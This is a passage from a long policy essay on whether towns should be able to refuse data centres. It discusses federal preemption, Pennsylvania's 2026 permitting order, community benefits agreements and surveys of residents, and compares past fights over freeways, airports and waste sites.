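The same question affects the precedents for federal intervention. A Bloomberg Law article summarised by the law firm Bracewell (2026) pointed to fights over gas pipelines and long-distance power lines, which are routes and so have the same problem as the freeway. They are a good precedent for overruling a township that blocks a campus's power line, but a weaker one for overruling a township that refuses the campus itself. Britschgi preferred the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which stopped local governments from using zoning to block mobile phone towers. But a tower has to be near the phones it serves, and the act still let local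 governments decide most individual sites, as long as they did not shut out service altogether.

Even if data centres still get built under a local veto, they may go to the places least able to resist. The AI Now Institute shares this worry and wants a national halt, but its *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* recommends that any federal rules in such a law leave state and local powers intact. A state board could also address the problem by spreading data centres fairly, which would require some towns to accept one.

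### National security and competition with China

Deptula, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, called data centres and their energy supply "foundational to American military power" in *Blocking the construction of data centers is a national security risk*. The White House made the same connection in *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), a fact sheet on a July 2025 executive order. If China gained a military advantage because the United States had too little computing capacity, the whole country would suffer the consequences, so no township could claim the right to accept that risk for everyone else.

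This gives the country an interest in how much capacity it has and how soon, but not necessarily in any single campus. If a developer moves a project from Pennsylvania to Ohio, national capacity stays the same. The argument works only if refusals prevent construction, delay it badly or send it abroad, as the Washington Examiner's *Build the cloud here, or China will there* warned. The American Edge Project, a technology advocacy group, counted 2,788 American data centres in development in 2026. Heatmap News linked 20 cancellations in the first quarter to opposition, under 1 percent of that number, although cancellations were rising and the cancelled projects may have been unusually large.

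Opponents of a local veto can reply that the same reasoning would excuse every refusal. No single campus matters much, but the country will have too little capacity if every town leaves hosting to another. This is a good reply, but it supports a rule about total capacity. Congress could assign each state a share to host and let the state choose the sites, much as California sets housing targets for its cities. A town could still turn away a bad project if the state had a better site. To overrule a town on one campus, the government would need to show that the site had something the alternatives lacked.

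A few projects might pass that test. The one in Box Elder County is meant to provide data services to the military, which gives it a better claim than a data centre used mostly for streaming video. The federal government also has its own land, and the July order, the White House's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), directs agencies to make sites there available.

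More capacity may not always serve the national interest. The Atlantic Council, a foreign policy institute in Washington, warned that if demand for AI falls short, other electricity customers will pay for the unused power plants. It wanted the federal government to track the risk of oversupply while respecting states' right to assess projects.

People who worry about China also disagree about local control. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on competition with China, supports local moratoriums until developers meet conditions "to the community's satisfaction", according to his campaign site, John Moolenaar for Congress. The *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026), from the University of Virginia's National Security Institute, holds that American security will depend on data centres, but treats public support as a resource the industry needs, like land or water. If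 that is right, overruling towns could make later projects harder to build. Trump has also weakened the case for haste by saying in an interview that the United States leads China in AI "by a lot" (Axios, *Trump says communities that oppose data centers are "making a mistake"*, 2026). His supporters could answer that data centres keep the country ahead.

### Disagreement over whether preemption can pass

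Opponents of local vetoes disagree about whether a higher level of government will limit them. Housing advocates have had some success persuading states to limit local refusals. Britschgi wrote in Reason in September 2026 that this was unlikely to work for data centres, because large majorities now opposed having them nearby and governors who once courted the industry were restricting it. He thought federal action was more promising, because concern about the AI race still gave data centres some support in Washington. He was a little too pessimistic about the states, since West Virginia and several others have limited what local governments may do.

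Overcash (2026) argued in *How Trump can fight data center bans* that the president already had the legal tools to override state moratoriums. Scott Segal of Bracewell told Bloomberg Law that the country would not end up refusing to build data centres, because "it's too important."

The administration's formal position is more cautious than Trump's posts. In its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the White House asks Congress to override many state AI laws, but not state zoning laws or the states' authority over where AI infrastructure goes. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, had already said that preemption "would not force communities to host data centers they don't want", according to Business Insider's *White House AI Czar says Trump isn't trying to force data centers*. Some House Republicans had wanted to go further. The Center for American Progress Action,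 a liberal advocacy group, pointed out that their 2025 budget bill would have blocked state and local limits on data centres along with other AI rules, but the Senate removed that part.

Trump has also had trouble persuading his own party. After Governor Greg Abbott of Texas, a Republican, called for a pause, Trump said it would be a mistake for the state to refuse an industry that "could be bigger than oil" (Goldenstein, 2026). Eric Eve, a consultant who has worked for companies on large infrastructure projects, said in a report carried by the Daily Herald that no president could give the companies all the help they need. He advised them to go to the neighbourhoods and listen.

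## The case for approval on conditions, and whether it wins consent

Eve's advice to go to the neighbourhoods and listen is close to a third view of how much say a community should have. On this view, most data centres should go ahead if their developers meet binding standards and share the gains with the people nearby. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) advises legislators to "resist the impulse to stop technology" and write safeguards instead. It accepts temporary moratoriums if officials use the time to gather data and negotiate with developers. Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, has made a version of this view state policy, and some of the largest technology companies have accepted parts of it.

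Conditions might make a data centre fair to its neighbours without persuading them to accept it. If a town refuses a project that meets every reasonable condition, someone has to decide whether the project goes ahead anyway. Brookings mostly leaves that question open. Shapiro answered it in the Pennsylvania Governor's Office's *Governor Shapiro Signs Executive Order Demanding Data Center Developers Comply* (2026), telling developers to accept the state's requirements and "get the community where you want to build to say 'yes'", though the order he signed that day is less absolute.

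### Pennsylvania's order

*Executive Order 2026-05* (Pennsylvania Governor's Office, 2026) took effect on 18 August 2026. It covers new state environmental permit applications for any data centre with a peak demand above 25 megawatts, a tenth of the size of the invented campus described earlier. Unlike New York's pause, it still lets developers apply.

The order is based on standards called the Governor's Responsible Infrastructure Development (GRID) requirements. Barnes & Thornburg's *Pennsylvania Tightens Permitting Rules for Large Data Centers* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists the main ones. A developer must secure enough electricity for its full peak demand and pay all the grid costs that its project causes. It must buy 10 percent of its energy from clean sources in Pennsylvania, rising to 32 percent by 2035. It must also limit its backup generators and, where feasible, recycle its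 cooling water.

The economic requirements look easier to meet. *What Shapiro's new data center order does* (Meyer, 2026) lists them as at least $250 million of investment, 200 construction jobs and 50 permanent jobs that pay at least 125 percent of the state's average wage. Going by the Virginia audit's staffing figures, a large campus would probably reach the headcount anyway, though some of those jobs might pay too little to count.

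A developer that accepts the standards goes through these steps:

1. It tells the state's Department of Environmental Protection what it plans to build and that it intends to comply.
2. It meets the department, lists the permits it needs and says when it obtained, or will obtain, local approval.
3. It signs a *consent order and agreement*, an enforceable contract with the department that contains the standards.
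4. It applies for its permits, and the department reviews each application as it arrives.
5. It shows that the project fits the local comprehensive plan and has every local zoning and subdivision approval. Only then does the department issue permits, each one as it is ready.

A developer that declines the standards can still build, but more slowly. The department will not start reviewing its applications until the developer has all its local approvals and any authorisation it needs to withdraw water or discharge wastewater. The department will then issue no permit until it has received and reviewed every application, so one late document delays every permit. The developer also loses the state's guarantees on decision times and its exemption from the 6 percent sales tax, which is worth $60 million on $1 billion of servers and other equipment.

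Meyer reported that under the old practice, a developer could obtain state permits and break ground before it had local zoning approval. David Sanko, who heads the state's association of township supervisors, told her that local officials can feel pressure to approve a project once work has begun. The order removes that pressure on both tracks. This helps a township that can refuse a project, although it may still have to defend the refusal in court. It does little for a township where the zoning code allows data centres by right, because the developer can take the staff's approval to the state.

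The order can also leave a township less well informed. *Pennsylvania Data Center Order Makes Consent Agreements Key*, an analysis by another law firm, Saul Ewing, points out that if a developer declines the standards, the township has to decide without input from the state's environmental reviewers. If the developer signs, the state can study the project while the township deliberates.

Shapiro's order bans nondisclosure agreements for data centre projects only at agencies under the governor's control, although his office announced that such agreements were no longer allowed. A county's development office, like the one in the invented example, could still sign one. Agreements the state had already signed remain in force.

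Other gaps concern enforcement. PennFuture's *Governor Shapiro's Data Center Executive Order*, a guide from a Pennsylvania environmental group, warns that the department negotiates each consent order separately, so developers may get different terms. In the presentation *Executive Order 2026-05*, Robinson (2026), the governor's deputy chief of staff, promised "some flexibility" and noted that the order does not apply to related infrastructure that is not itself a data centre, which would presumably exclude a separate gas plant built to power a campus. Residents cannot sue under the order, and a later governor can rescind it. A signed consent order is stronger because it lets the department audit the operator and sets automatic penalties for breaches, and the department may be able to revoke the permits.

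Large companies seem to find the bargain acceptable. Amazon and the data centre developer QTS agreed on 4 December 2026 to follow the requirements (Jad, 2026, *Developers, including Amazon, are aligning with Shapiro's data center requirements*). Amazon's commitment covers its projects in three northeastern counties. Smaller developers with no customer yet may find it much harder to promise a full power supply in advance, which is partly the aim. More than 100 data centres have reportedly been proposed in the state, but the department had received permit applications for only 20 when Shapiro signed the order.

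### Community benefits agreements

Pennsylvania's standards also call for a community benefits agreement, a contract in which a developer promises money, jobs or limits on harm to the people near its project. Morgan Lewis' *Governor Shapiro Issues Executive Order Imposing New Requirements for Data Centers* (2026) describes this as a duty to *offer* an agreement covering matters such as noise, traffic, air quality and emergency response, while the governor's office says developers must *enter into* one. If the duty is only to offer, a developer could satisfy it with terms the community rejects.

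The Great Plains Institute's *Aligning Data Centers with Sustainability Goals*, a handbook for local governments, distinguishes community benefits agreements from development agreements. A developer signs a development agreement with the local government, which can ask only for things reasonably connected to the project's impacts. The developer signs a community benefits agreement with residents' groups, unions or other local organisations, and in some states with the local government.

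In a typical negotiation, local groups form a coalition and decide what they want. They bargain while the developer still needs something, usually a rezoning vote, because they have little to trade afterwards. In return for the developer's promises, they agree to support the project or at least not to oppose it. The agreement for a data centre in Lancaster, Pennsylvania, covers clean energy, noise, air quality, local hiring, waste heat and the cooling system. Communities in Georgia wanted electric vehicle chargers, broadband, job training, green space and better drainage, according to *The Infrastructure Equation* (2026). A private coalition can ask for benefits such as chargers or broadband even if a county might struggle to justify them as a response to a data centre's impacts.

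That freedom shrinks if the state makes the agreement a condition of a permit. Reed Smith's *Pennsylvania governor signs executive order imposing new requirements on data center development* (2026) warns that Pennsylvania's standards will have to be reconciled with Supreme Court cases such as *Koontz v. St. Johns River Water Management District* (2013). *Koontz* held that the rule that permit conditions must match a project's impacts also applies to demands for money. Pennsylvania could answer that a developer may decline the standards and still get its permits. That defence is weaker if the slower track is too slow for anyone to use, and the administration has argued that building without a consent order would be extremely unlikely.

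If the cooling fans break a noise limit, a residents' association that signed the contract can sue for damages or for an order to comply, but a neighbour who did not sign usually cannot. The association may also have run out of money by the time the problem appears. The contract also needs to bind any company that later buys the campus. The Great Plains Institute recommends measurable targets and public reporting. Mesa, Arizona, used a stronger tool in a development agreement, which requires the developer to reach project milestones before the city releases more water. The city can therefore put pressure on the developer without first winning a lawsuit.

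### What companies pledged in 2026

By August 2026, seven of the largest AI companies had signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge. They promised to build, bring or buy new power supplies for their data centres and to pay for all the new infrastructure needed to deliver the electricity. On local engagement, Microsoft promised in January to stop using nondisclosure agreements and to publish more about its water use.

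These promises address a real worry. In a survey reported in *People against data centers are really opposed to a 'bad bargain'* (Fernandez, 2026), three-quarters of respondents said they would be more supportive of data centres if developers offset residents' costs instead of raising them. But the pledge on electricity is not binding, and a company cannot fulfil it alone, because regulators decide how a utility divides its costs among customers. Shapiro could not settle this by order either. He instructed a special counsel to argue before the state's utility commission that data centres should bear these costs.

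The public seems to see the weakness of a voluntary pledge. Polling by the Rainey Center, a policy research group, found that 56 percent of voters supported the pledge, but only 15 percent thought a voluntary commitment was enough. About 61 percent wanted Congress to make it law.

### The price of support for a data centre

The *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026), from the University of Virginia's National Security Institute, surveyed more than 3,200 American adults in June and found that about 65 percent opposed a data centre in their local area. The researchers asked the 2,642 people who did not already support one how large a one-time tax rebate for all local residents would have to be to win their support. The median answer was $10,000, but 22 percent said it would have to exceed $1 million.

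If respondents meant what they said, a rebate of $10,000 would win over half of the non-supporters, or about 41 percent of the whole sample. Added to the 17 percent or so who already supported a data centre, and assuming none of those changed their minds, that would make a majority of nearly 60 percent. The institute put the cost at $240 million for a county of median size. A company building a campus for several billion dollars could perhaps afford that, but the developer of a single building probably could not. The median price was also $10,000 among people with household incomes under $75,000, but $50,000 among those above $150,000, so a developer seeking consent at the lowest price would end up building in poorer places.

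People can agree to a hypothetical rebate much more easily than they can accept a real campus. Only respondents who did not support a data centre were asked to name a price, so the survey also could not detect supporters who would turn against one because of the money.

A Swiss study found that offering residents money made them less willing to host a nuclear waste repository. In 1993 the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee surveyed residents of Wolfenschiessen, a village that was a candidate site. About 51 percent said they would accept the repository. When the same people were asked whether they would accept it if the Swiss parliament paid every resident a yearly sum, acceptance fell to about 25 percent. Larger offers barely raised it. Frey and Oberholzer-Gee argued in *The Cost of Price Incentives* (1997) that many residents had been willing to host the waste as a civic duty,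 and that the payment weakened this motive. They found little evidence that a generous offer had made the repository seem more dangerous. The repository was never built, because voters in the surrounding canton rejected it in 1995 and again in 2002.

I doubt that payment would backfire this badly for data centres. Half the village accepted the repository without payment, so there was a lot of support to lose. Fewer than one in five Americans in the Virginia survey supported a local data centre, so even if payment turned all of them against it, support would fall by less than the 26 points lost in Switzerland. People are also less likely to feel a civic duty to host a private company's servers than to take their country's nuclear waste.

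### What residents want from a developer

A later Virginia experiment suggests that local benefits matter, but that people do not expect them from data centres. *The Data Center Backlash is Not About Data Centers* (Cole, 2026) reports a survey of 809 adults who each judged either a data centre, a warehouse, a nuclear power plant or a landfill within 10 miles of home. Their willingness to accept the facility depended largely on whether they expected it to benefit their town or city. Data centres ranked lowest on local benefits, although respondents thought they helped the country almost as much as nuclear plants did. A third of the people who judged a warehouse mentioned jobs, always favourably. Only 15 percent of those who judged a data centre mentioned jobs, and a fifth of that group were sceptical.

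The respondents also rated data centre developers the most opportunistic of the four kinds of builder, meaning the most willing to break promises or hurt the community to get ahead. Voluntary pledges are therefore a poor way to win residents over. Money paid before construction, or a permit that the state can revoke, requires less trust in the developer.

The kind of benefit matters too. In the June survey, supporters most often mentioned jobs, community and the future, while opponents mentioned water, resources and the environment. A school fund does not address a resident's concern about their well. Axios' *Electricity rates aren't top concern about data centers, poll shows* (2026) reports that in a November 2025 YouGov survey of 1,000 people, concern about a community's quality of life counted twice as much as electricity prices in explaining support. Lower bills alone would therefore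 leave much of the opposition in place.

E&E News' *What do people know about data centers* describes a poll in which support for a local data centre halved if monthly energy bills rose by $10. That is $120 a year, far less than the $10,000 it would take to win over the median non-supporter in Virginia's survey. The two polls asked different people different questions, but together they suggest that a developer should make sure nobody's bill goes up before it spends money on gifts.

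Some residents want conditions that only a state or national government could offer. The AI Policy Institute's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026), from an advocacy group that favours AI regulation, reported that opposition fell from 57 to 38 percent when the proposal included AI safety rules.

*Most Americans Say "Not in My Backyard" to AI Data Centers*, an analysis by the property company Redfin, found that taxes on data centre equipment are probably contributing to a surge in education spending in Northern Virginia. Yet The Spokesman-Review reported that frustration is growing in Virginia even where local leaders can point to lower property taxes and well-funded services. Loudoun County ended by-right approval despite its large revenue from data centres. The revenue may have secured two decades of acceptance, and residents may now have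 had enough. Tax revenue is also easy to overlook because it reaches people as a bill that did not rise, while the noise and power lines are obvious.

Voters elsewhere have been even less receptive. *Data Center Constructions in the United States* (2026) found that every November 2026 ballot question that asked voters to endorse development failed. Those votes do not show how people would respond to a specific offer of money, but they suggest that such an offer would have to overcome opposition from a large majority.

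### Hazardous waste in Massachusetts and nuclear waste in Canada

A 1980 Massachusetts act required developers of hazardous waste facilities to negotiate safety measures and compensation with a committee formed by the host town. If the two sides deadlocked, the state could send the dispute to arbitration. The act also limited a town's power to use zoning to keep a facility out. Over the following decade, developers made several proposals but built none of them.

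The failure is evidence against one version of conditional approval, in which a town may bargain over terms but not refuse. Residents who expected an arbitrator to impose the facility had good reason to fight the proposal from the start instead of negotiating its terms. It is weaker evidence about what happens when a town can refuse. Hazardous waste also frightens people more than servers do, so a data centre might have done better even under the same law.

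Canada let communities volunteer to host a deep repository for used nuclear fuel. In 2010 its Nuclear Waste Management Organization, which the nuclear power companies fund, invited them to express interest. Twenty-two did so, and they could withdraw while the organisation studied their areas. In 2024 it chose a site in northwestern Ontario after the town of Ignace and Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation had both agreed to go forward. Ignace's agreement is worth about C$170 million over some 80 years. South Bruce, the other finalist, was offered considerably more money and also said yes, but only 51 percent voted in favour.

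So people will sometimes agree to host something they fear if they are paid, have years to study it and can withdraw from the process. But the volunteers were not typical. Ignace is a small, remote town that needed the money, and most Canadian communities never volunteered. The consent was also incomplete. The site is about 40 kilometres from Ignace, and Eagle Lake First Nation, which regards it as part of its territory, went to court because the organisation had not treated the First Nation as a host.

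Pennsylvania's order resembles the Canadian process more than the Massachusetts one, because townships that can refuse a project keep that power. But the developer still chooses the site, and the township responds. A state could instead invite towns to volunteer before any company buys land, which should be easier for data centres than for nuclear waste because many more sites would be suitable. The Canadian search took 14 years, though, and few data centre developers would wait even a fraction of that.

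## Freeways and airports: how public review became compulsory

When a freeway or runway is planned in the United States, the law requires officials to explain the project, hear objections and answer them in writing. Few private projects go through such a formal review. But towns in the path of the freeway or beside the runway can rarely opt out, unlike the Canadian towns that volunteered to host nuclear waste, which could withdraw while the search for a site went on.

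Public review became compulsory for freeways and airports partly because the builder is usually a public body. A company that owns industrial land can answer neighbours' objections by claiming a right to use the land under published rules, but a state highway department has no such right. It spends public money for the public's benefit, so people can fairly ask it to show that the road is worth building and the route is good.

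The builder can also take land by compulsory purchase, so a family whose home is on a freeway's route has to move but gets compensation. A hearing partly makes up for the family's lost right to refuse, if it takes place before officials settle the route.

Federal money has the largest legal effect. The federal government paid 90 percent of the cost of building most interstate highways, and Congress attached conditions to the money. Federal funding also usually brings a project under NEPA. Under its current procedures, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA, 2025) presumes that NEPA applies when it helps fund airport development. But when someone gives notice of plans to build an airport, the agency gives only an advisory opinion, which it treats as outside the act. A private airstrip with no federal funding is therefore in much the same position as the invented 250-megawatt campus on private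 land. Nearly all large passenger airports take federal grants, so few of them avoid review this way.

### The freeway revolts

The Federal-Aid Highway Act of 1950 first required state highway departments to hold, or at least offer, hearings on certain projects that affected towns. Many shopkeepers at the time feared that a bypass would take away their passing trade. Congress kept the requirement as section 128 of title 23 of the US Code when it reorganised highway law in 1958. According to a court opinion published by the Environmental Law Reporter (1974), the 1958 text required states to consider only the economic effects of a road's location.

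Those hearings came late in the planning. Brooks and Liscow (2021) explain in *Infrastructure Costs*, their study of interstate spending, that planners had outlined most of the system's routes by the early 1950s, before Congress provided large sums for construction in 1956. States chose the precise alignments afterwards. A resident could ask for the road to run a few streets away, but it was much harder to argue that the city did not need it.

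Many urban freeway sections cut through dense neighbourhoods, often Black ones with little political power. The Federal Highway Administration acknowledges in a history of the period that the expressways "often proved disruptive and controversial" once construction began. Residents organised against them in San Francisco, Boston, Baltimore, New Orleans, Washington and other cities, in protests known as the freeway revolts. In 1959 San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted against seven of the ten freeways planned for the city. The vote mattered because California needed a city's agreement to close its streets for a freeway. Opponents in Boston had no such power, but they persuaded the governor, Francis Sargent, to halt most highway building in the inner metropolitan area in 1970.

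Congress expanded the hearing requirement while these fights went on. According to the amendment notes published by OpenJurist, in 1968 it added social effects, environmental effects and consistency with local planning to what states had to consider. In 1970 it also required states to report on the alternatives they had considered. NEPA took effect the same year.

*Interstates and the Cities*, a history of the revolts from 1966 to 1973, places less weight on legislation and argues that the crucial response was how the new Department of Transportation carried out policy. Its leaders had to finish the interstates, but they weighed that goal against the damage the roads were doing. In 1969, for example, Secretary John Volpe cancelled an expressway along the riverfront of New Orleans's French Quarter. If this account is right, hearings probably helped most where the deciding official was already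 open to dropping the road, and might have had little effect where the official was less sympathetic.

Until the Federal-Aid Highway Act of 1973, a city that turned down a freeway also generally lost the federal funding that came with it. The act let governors and local officials jointly give up an urban interstate section and spend an equivalent sum on public transport, as Boston did to help pay for subway lines. A town that turns away a data centre has no such option, since the tax revenue goes to whichever place accepts the project.

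### Parkland and Overton Park

The strictest rule from this period protects parks and can rule out a route, whereas NEPA requires only a study. Section 4(f) of the Department of Transportation Act of 1966, together with a matching highway law, stops the Secretary of Transportation from funding a highway through a public park if a "feasible and prudent" alternative exists. If there is none, the project must include "all possible planning to minimize harm".

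The test case came from Memphis, where Tennessee planned to run a six-lane interstate through Overton Park, a 342-acre city park with a zoo and an old forest. Transportation Secretary John Volpe approved the route without formally explaining why no other route would do. Local residents and conservation groups sued, and in *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park, Inc. v. Volpe* (1971) the U.S. Supreme Court overturned lower-court rulings that had favoured the government.

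The government had argued that the Secretary could balance the loss of parkland against cost, safety and the disruption other routes would cause. The Court objected that a route through a park is nearly always cheaper and displaces fewer people, because the public already owns the land and nobody lives there. If the Secretary could weigh those advantages against the loss of parkland, roads would usually go through parks, and Congress would have had no reason to pass a special law. The Court concluded that Congress meant protecting parkland to take priority, except where the alternatives had truly unusual problems.

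The case also made it easier to challenge other official decisions. The government can avoid judicial review where Congress has left a matter wholly to an agency's discretion, but the Supreme Court held that section 4(f) gave judges a standard to apply. They had to examine closely whether the Secretary had stayed within his authority and could reasonably have believed that there was no acceptable alternative. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Supreme Court Construes Parkland Statutes and Delineates Role of Courts* (1971), written that month, described this part of the ruling as being as important as the protection of parks. The Court sent the dispute back for a full review, the state eventually gave up the route, and no interstate runs through the park today.

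Section 4(f) also covers wildlife refuges and historic sites, but it does not protect ordinary houses. It can even make things worse for the people who live in them, because a road that has to avoid a park may go through their neighbourhood instead. The rule leaves the decision with federal officials and judges. Memphis residents could enforce it in court, but they never got a vote on the road.

### What a new freeway must go through today

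Section 128 still applies. Under the text in govinfo's *Public hearings*, a state that plans a federally funded highway through or around a city, town or village must certify that it has held public hearings or offered them. The details are in federal regulations. According to eCFR's *Environmental Impact and Related Procedures* (2025), a new freeway, or a highway of four or more lanes on a new route, normally needs a full environmental impact statement. The process then runs roughly as follows:

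1. The state highway department notifies the Federal Highway Administration, which announces the study in the Federal Register. The public can comment on what the road is for and which alternatives officials should study.
2. Within 90 days of that announcement, the agencies adopt a plan for coordinating the review, including a schedule.
3. They publish a draft that compares a reasonable range of alternatives and explains why they dropped the others. People normally have 45 to 60 days to comment.
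4. The state holds a hearing or offers one. If it holds one, the draft must be available at least 15 days beforehand. Officials explain the likely effects, how the state will buy land and what help displaced people will get. The state later sends a transcript to the federal agency, with the public's written statements.
5. The agencies answer the substantive comments in a final statement. The federal agency then records its decision and its reasons, usually in the same document.
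6. The state may now complete the design, buy the land and build.

The biggest difference from a data centre is that a highway department cannot finish the design or buy the land until the review is over, with a few exceptions such as buying out an owner in hardship. A data centre developer may have done both before the public hears about the project.

Promises made in a highway review also bind the state. If the final statement commits the state to a noise wall, it must build the wall unless the federal agency agrees in writing to drop or change it. Residents do not have to negotiate a separate contract, such as a community benefits agreement, to make these promises binding.

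Few highway projects go through all of this. The rules exempt resurfacing, many safety improvements and most work inside an existing road's boundaries from detailed study. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, reported an estimate that about 96 percent of federally approved highway projects in 2009 had such exemptions, called categorical exclusions, and about 1 percent needed a full impact statement. The state must offer a hearing if a road needs a lot of land, would seriously harm adjoining property or would have other significant effects. If nobody asks for the hearing, it may not be held.

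The federal check can also be weaker where a state has taken over the Federal Highway Administration's role in environmental reviews by agreement, as California and Texas have done. The state department that wants the road then also approves the study of its effects, although opponents can still sue.

### Airport grants and airport noise

Airport projects come under federal review mainly when they need federal funding or the FAA's approval to change an airport's layout plan, the official drawing of its present and future facilities. The FAA still has authority over only some of these changes. Federal funding here includes grants and passenger facility charges, which airports add to tickets with the agency's permission. The FAA must prepare a full impact statement if a project is likely to have significant effects even after measures to reduce them. The topics it considers include noise, air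 quality, farmland, water and children's health.

Under the grant law, the Secretary may approve a development grant only if satisfied that the interests of communities in or near the project "have been given fair consideration", according to the statute published by govinfo. For a new airport, a new runway or a major runway extension, the airport must also certify that the public had an opportunity for a hearing, according to OpenJurist's *49 USC 47106*. Under the rules in the eCFR, the airport publishes a notice in a local newspaper, and people have at least 30 days to ask for a hearing. The airport must also certify that local communities have representation or notice, according to a summary by PolicyRisk.

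Under a further condition, similar to the parkland rule, the Secretary may fund a new runway that would significantly harm natural resources only after finding that no possible and prudent alternative exists and that the airport has taken every reasonable step to limit the harm. "Fair consideration" is a much weaker requirement, because the Secretary must consider what a town wants but may still fund the runway.

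Congress set up a separate planning system for airport noise in 1979. The FAA measures noise with the day-night average sound level, a yearly average that counts each night flight as if it were 10 decibels louder. The agency generally treats homes as compatible with levels below 65 decibels, though the average can stay below that level even when a small number of very loud flights wake people up. Joining the programme is voluntary. A participating airport maps the noise around it, consults the public and local governments, and proposes remedies such as soundproofing houses, buying them or changing flight paths. If the FAA approves the plan, the airport can apply for federal money to carry it out.

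An airport also has limited power to make promises about noise. Under a 1990 law, it generally cannot ban newer aircraft at night without the airlines' agreement or the FAA's approval, so a town that accepted a runway in return for quiet nights might not get them. A data centre company controls its own fans and generators, so it can more easily make an enforceable promise about noise.

### Changes in 2025 and 2026

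After the general NEPA regulations were withdrawn, both transport agencies still had rules that referred to them. The highway, railroad and transit agencies published revised rules in July 2025 and made them final on 1 September 2026 in the Department of Transportation's *National Environmental Policy Act Regulations* (2026). The final rule applied immediately, and the Federal Transit Administration told project sponsors that projects already under way were not exempt.

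Some commenters feared that the public would lose its say. The Department of Transportation replied that it had made no substantive changes to public involvement, and the hearing and comment requirements remain in the rules. Most of the changes concern what the study covers. The old general regulations required agencies to consider indirect and cumulative effects, such as the combined harm from a new road and the factories already nearby. The new highway rules use the broader phrase "reasonably foreseeable" and do not define it. When commenters complained about the loss of requirements on climate change and on harm to poor and minority communities, the department pointed out that President Trump had revoked the executive orders behind those requirements. Residents can still raise these subjects at a hearing, but they may find little about them in the study.

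The FAA replaced its 2015 NEPA procedures on 30 June 2025, with immediate effect, and asked for comments afterwards. It now considers only the project at hand when deciding whether NEPA applies and what level of review is needed. AAAE's summary for airport managers, *DOT and FAA Release Updated NEPA Implementation Guidance*, found new exclusions for airport projects but no meaningful change in how the agency assesses noise.

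The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act may change highway lawsuits less than lawsuits over other projects. Congress had already cut the time for challenging most federal highway approvals to 150 days in 2012, so the act's deadline mainly extends that rule to other projects. Its other limits on lawsuits could matter more. The act also requires agencies to rewrite their procedures, so the rules of September 2026 may not last long. The transport department had already said it might seek further changes to speed up reviews, and it put off considering a suggestion to drop newspaper notices.

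### Where a town can refuse

Most of these laws give the public a right to be consulted. A state highway department can still build a road that everyone at the hearing opposed, provided it has studied the alternatives, answered the comments and met the other legal requirements.

Some state laws go further. Minnesota requires a city's approval for the layout of many state highway projects that need land, add capacity or change access. If the city refuses, the state can take the dispute to an appeal board, and on an interstate it can proceed even if the board sides with the city. Cities therefore have less bargaining power over interstates, the roads most likely to divide them, than over ordinary state highways.

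Regional planning gives local governments another kind of influence. In a large urban area, a highway project generally cannot receive federal money unless the governor and a regional board of mostly local officials have approved a spending programme that includes it. The board can leave a road out, but its members also represent the drivers who would use the road, so a single town can easily lose the vote. This is fairly close to the regional decision that the affected-interests principle seemed to favour for data centres.

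Ownership matters more for airports. A city that owns an airport can decide not to expand it. A neighbouring town, which may be under the flight path, has only a right to be heard, unless the project needs something that the town controls.

### Votes on airports in Denver, Munich and western France

In the 1980s Denver wanted to replace Stapleton Airport with a much larger one on farmland in neighbouring Adams County. It planned to annex the land, but the Colorado constitution allowed that only if the county's voters agreed. Before the vote, the two governments negotiated an agreement that set noise limits for nearby communities and required Denver to pay if it exceeded them and failed to correct the violations.

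Adams County voters approved the annexation in May 1988, with about 56 percent in favour. Denver voters backed the airport a year later with about 63 percent, and it opened in 1995. In 2015 Denver needed approval from voters in both places to use more of the airport's land for business, and it agreed to share the resulting tax revenue with Adams County.

The Denver case is good evidence that the power to refuse a project can produce better terms, and that people will sometimes approve a very large one. But Adams County was in an unusually strong position. Denver, unlike many data centre developers, had few other places to build, and the county could expect jobs and development around the airport.

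In June 2012, Munich voted on a third runway for its airport, which is about 30 kilometres from the city, near the towns of Freising and Erding, so most voters would not live beside the runway. A regional authority had approved it in 2011, but the city owned 23 percent of the airport company and could block the investment. About 54 percent of those who voted opposed the runway, on a turnout of about 33 percent. The result formally bound the city for only one year, but its leaders continued to respect it, and the runway was still unbuilt more than a decade later. Many residents of Freising had no vote of their own but got the outcome they wanted because Munich owned shares in the airport company.

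The French state had planned a new airport at Notre-Dame-des-Landes, a village near Nantes, since the 1960s. By June 2016, when the government held an advisory vote on the airport, protesters had occupied the site for years and courts had rejected many of the opponents' challenges. The government chose to include the whole department of Loire-Atlantique in the vote, and about 55 percent supported the airport on a turnout of 51 percent. In the village itself, nearly three-quarters voted against it. The occupation continued after the vote.

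In January 2018 a new government abandoned the airport anyway. Mediators had presented improvements to the existing Nantes airport as a workable alternative, and the prime minister, Édouard Philippe, said the project could not succeed in a region so evenly divided. Supporters had good reason to feel cheated, because they had won the vote the government asked for. But the vote had not changed the minds of the people on the site, and clearing them would have taken a large police operation. Opponents could also argue that the government had drawn the voting boundary to include many people who would use the airport and few who would live beside it.

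### How long the reviews take

The Council on Environmental Quality found in 2020 that agencies had taken an average of 4.5 years to complete the full impact statements they issued from 2010 to 2018. The median was 3.5 years, so a minority of very slow reviews raised the average. Highway statements were among the slowest, at more than seven years on average. In January 2025, the council reported that the median for all agencies had fallen below three years. Congress now sets a two-year deadline, though agencies can extend it.

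Formal public participation takes up little of the review time. A 60-day comment period is less than 4 percent of a 4.5-year review. Much of the rest goes to technical studies, consultation between agencies, redesigns and waiting for money. Public opposition can still slow a review indirectly, because an agency that expects a lawsuit has reason to do more detailed studies.

The published figures also leave out some of the work. The council counted from the official announcement of a study to the final decision, but highway agencies now begin defining the project and its alternatives before that announcement. Some of the recent improvement may therefore come from doing more of the work before the announcement. None of these figures includes any years a state spends looking for construction money or buying land.

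### Whether citizens made the interstates more expensive

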